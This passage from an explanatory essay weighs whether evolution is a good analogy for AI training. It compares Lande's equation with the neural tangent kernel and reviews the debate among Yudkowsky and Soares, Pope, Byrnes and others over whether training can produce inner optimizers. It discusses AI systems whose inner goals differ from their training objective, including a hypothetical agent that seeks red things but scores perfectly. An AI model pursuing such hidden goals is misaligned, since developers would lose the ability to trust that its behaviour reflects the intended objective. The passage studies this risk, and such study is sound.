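The genome's small size, which favours compact growth rules, widens the difference. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares's (2025) online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. In their example, genes for real friendliness may be a simpler way to make an animal seem friendly than a complete guide to faking it, whereas a network trained by gradient descent has room to store a vast number of conversational patterns. By the same reasoning,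 the network has room for heuristics where a genome might have to rely on search.

They also estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, performs at most about 500 sequential steps for each word or part of a word it writes. A longer search has to continue in the text it writes. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before receiving a reward are closer to animals in this respect, because they take many inner steps per weight update. But their weights carry over to the next problem, and training can reinforce the reasoning itself. The difference in inner steps per update makes inner optimizers less likely in ordinary networks than in brains, but it matters less for models that reason at length.

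### Noise where nothing is at stake

Mutation can alter any part of a genome, including parts that do nothing. The noise in gradient descent comes from its small batches of examples, so it affects only weights that change the output on those examples.

Mutation changes parameters whether or not they affect behavior, but batch noise moves only weights that affect the output. Suppose each batch holds one example, and one example pushes weight $a$ up by 0.1 while another pushes it down by 0.1. Weight $a$ moves back and forth, but a weight $b$ that affects neither output stays where it is. Neutral drift can therefore assemble unused machinery that later becomes useful, but batch noise cannot build an inner optimizer out of weights that affect no output. Weight decay would shrink such weights towards zero. Training a single network also has no counterpart to the role of chance in which individuals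 reproduce.

Few weights have exactly no effect, however, and the training method determines how far the nearly neutral ones move. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) places Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, in a family of methods that rescale their steps according to the noise. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can move almost as far as one with large gradients. Adam brings training closer to evolution, but the difference in noise still makes an inner optimizer less likely to arise by drift in training.

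### Moving targets

The traits that evolution favours also change as other organisms change. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they spread while their neighbours are vulnerable. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that stop making it take over. Strains that drop the antidote too then replace those, and the toxin works again.

Selection can keep up with slow changes without producing learners, but learning helps when conditions change within a lifetime, as in the T-maze. Developers usually fix the loss function, and often the data as well, which gives a model time to memorize answers that work as well as a general method. In-context learning faded this way in several experiments. A fixed training objective therefore makes inner optimizers less likely if the same tasks keep returning. Developers can reverse this effect by supplying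 new tasks, or opponents that also learn.

### The same equation twice

Despite these differences, the equations for one generation of evolution and one step of training have nearly the same form, as supporters of selection for selectability point out. The biological one is Lande's equation:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta, \qquad \beta = \nabla \ln \bar W.$$

The change in average traits equals the genetic variation $G$ times the selection $\beta$, which is how steeply the logarithm of average fitness, $\bar W$, rises with each trait. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes this equation as literally gradient ascent.

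Suppose a bird's beak length and body size each have a genetic variance of 1, in suitable units, and a covariance of 0.5. If selection of strength 0.2 acts on beak length alone, then

$$\Delta\bar z = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Body size increases too, because birds with genes for longer beaks tend to have genes for larger bodies.

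For a neural network, let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta w = -\eta J^{T}\nabla_f L$, where $\nabla_f L$ is the loss slope for each output. Multiplying by $J$ gives the approximate training equation:

$$\Delta f = -\eta K\nabla_f L, \qquad K = JJ^{T}.$$

The matrix $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much correcting the output for one input changes the output for another. Suppose $K$ has the same entries as $G$ above, the learning rate is 0.1, and the network's score for a photograph of a cat is too low, with a loss slope of −2. A training step then raises the score for the cat by 0.2 and the score for a photograph of a fox by 0.1, although the network had made no error on the fox.

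The similarity between $G$ and $K$ is somewhat more than notational. If $c$ is the covariance of the genes and their effects add up, then $G = JcJ^{T}$, where $J$ now describes how genes affect traits. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* explicitly compares the genotype to a network's weights. If genes vary equally and independently, $G$ and $K$ have the same form.

But a shared form is weak evidence of shared behaviour, because almost any process that improves something in small steps can be written in that form. For any step $d$ that leads uphill on a slope $g$, there is a matrix $M$ of the same general type as $G$ and $K$ such that $d = Mg$, so writing a process this way adds little to the fact that it goes uphill. *Geometric Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives Lande's equation from random jumps and a rule for accepting them. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias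 law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes a single law for learning algorithms and natural selection. A law that broad cannot be used to distinguish the processes that produce inner optimizers from those that do not.

The two matrices also have different origins. $G$ comes from variation among individuals, so in a population of clones it is zero and selection has no effect until new mutations arise. $K$ depends on how sensitive a network's outputs are to its weights, so it is not zero even for a single network. $G$ also changes as selection proceeds. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, points out that Lande's equation assumes that genetic values, which biologists cannot observe directly, follow a bell curve. If fitness follows a bell curve instead, an alternative equation holds for any distribution of genetic values. Selection does not alter that equation's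 coefficients, so Houchmandzadeh suggests it for long-term studies.

A more serious limitation is that the kernel equation most closely matches Lande's equation when the kernel stays fixed, which happens only in idealized cases, such as extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move. Like kernel regression, such networks cannot form new circuits, so training cannot build an inner search in them.

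### Humans and genetic fitness

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, by having offspring and by helping relatives who share those genes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected humans only for fitness, yet people invented contraception and do not treat fitness as a goal. Steve Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes both and adds that people who wanted fitness would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. If the analogy holds, training an AI for an outcome will not by itself make the AI want that outcome.

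In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope argues that evolution selected genes that set up a learning process and reward circuits, such as those that make sweet food pleasant, rather than selecting human values directly. A person's values then form through experience. On this view, someone who knows the learning process, the rewards and the person's surroundings can't predict those values any better by also knowing the evolutionary history. The genome corresponds to the code a programmer writes before training, and a lifetime corresponds to the training run. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two networks trained on different data, not one network that behaves differently after training.

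Pope adds that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept. In Lande's terms, a trait that does not vary has a $G$ of zero, so selection cannot change it. Language models do have concepts of reward and of what their developers want, and gradient descent could strengthen either as a goal.

These are good reasons not to treat the gap between human goals and fitness as a forecast for AI. But Pope prefers to compare a person's reward circuits with that person's values, and these also differ. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they love. Pope accepts this and argues only that the relationship is more predictable than the one between fitness and human goals, since someone who grew up loving dogs rarely comes to want a world without them. In judging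 how training shapes goals, Pope at first gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to evolution, but later put much more weight on results from machine learning.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history does not make evolution worthless as evidence, because most historical comparisons would be worthless by that standard. Pope replies by returning to his example of an imaginary company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from its record, because their cars have no landmines. This answer is sound when the cause is known to be absent. For inner goals, however, part of the cause is present in both evolution and training, since both score behaviour without checking the goal behind it.

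Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but offers another story. In it, a designer called Ev builds human brains directly, chooses their drives to suit life in Africa 100,000 years ago, tests them there and leaves. When Ev returns today, people are exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev acts as a programmer, so Pope's objection does not apply, yet she is still surprised. But her surprise depends partly on her long absence, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them.

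Byrnes also discusses Kaj Sotala's argument that genetic fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. Suppose birds easily spot pale moths on sooty trees, so dark moths leave four surviving offspring each and pale moths leave three. Selection favours dark wings, and the difference in offspring measures how strongly. When the soot disappears, selection favours pale wings. Similarly, evolution selected people for hunger, sexual desire and care for their children, and people still have all of these.

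Evolved human traits spread because they led to surviving offspring, but today they often operate without doing so. Some drives, such as curiosity, also leave people to work out how to satisfy them, which leads to actions that were never subject to selection. A network's loss is a fixed formula, so it is easier to say what training selects for than what evolution selects for, but a low loss does not show what the network is optimizing for.

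Other critics deny that evolution failed. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) adds that people with stronger reproductive drives might never have built the industrial civilization that let the population grow so large. Both arguments are about outcomes, which can be good even when an agent's inner aim differs from the training objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors may seek red things instead and still get a perfect score as long as every door is red.

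*The evolution argument sucks* accepts the weak conclusion that a process which selects by one criterion can produce something with other goals. For any stronger conclusion, it argues that evidence from AI systems themselves now outweighs the analogy. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison, since breeders choose both the environment and the criterion, as AI developers do. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, which suggests that selecting on behaviour can produce reliable dispositions in the situations where the selection was applied.

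The human case shows that outer search can produce an inner optimizer whose aims differ from the outer objective, but not how often it does. Only a species that can plan could ask how often evolution produces planners, so the existence of human planners is weak evidence of how common that outcome is.

### Which biological results carry over

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists inner optimizers among the weaker parallels between evolution and training. The parallels are strongest for results about which outputs a search finds and weakest for results that depend on heredity.

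| Biological result | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many encodings give the same output, and selection on outputs cannot tell them apart | Yes | Many weight settings compute the same function |
| Common outputs tend to be simple | Yes | Random networks have the same bias, and training largely follows it |
| Selection can produce a system with other goals | Yes, as a possibility | Neither process checks goals, but the human case gives no rate |
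| A common variant can win before a fitter, rarer one appears | Weakened | Early solutions can block others, but gradients do not wait for a lucky mutation |
| Fixed rules can trap a search before it reaches learning | Weakened | Gradient descent also needs intermediate steps to help, but it adjusts many weights at once |
| Changing conditions favour learners | Weakened | Varied tasks do too, but the ability can fade if the tasks repeat |
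| Random changes favour robust solutions | Weakened | Batch noise has this effect but vanishes once the network fits every example exactly |
| Traits can spread by hitchhiking | Weakened | Reward can spread a trait that accompanies success, but through shared weights instead of shared ancestry |
| Neutral drift opens new routes | Weakened | Batch noise does not move weights that affect no output |
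| Useless traits can persist by chance | Mostly no | Weight decay shrinks circuits that do not lower the loss |
| A small genome favours compact growth rules | No, in ordinary training | Gradient descent sets each weight directly |
| Evolution needs inner learners because genes do not store experience | No | The weights store what training has learned |
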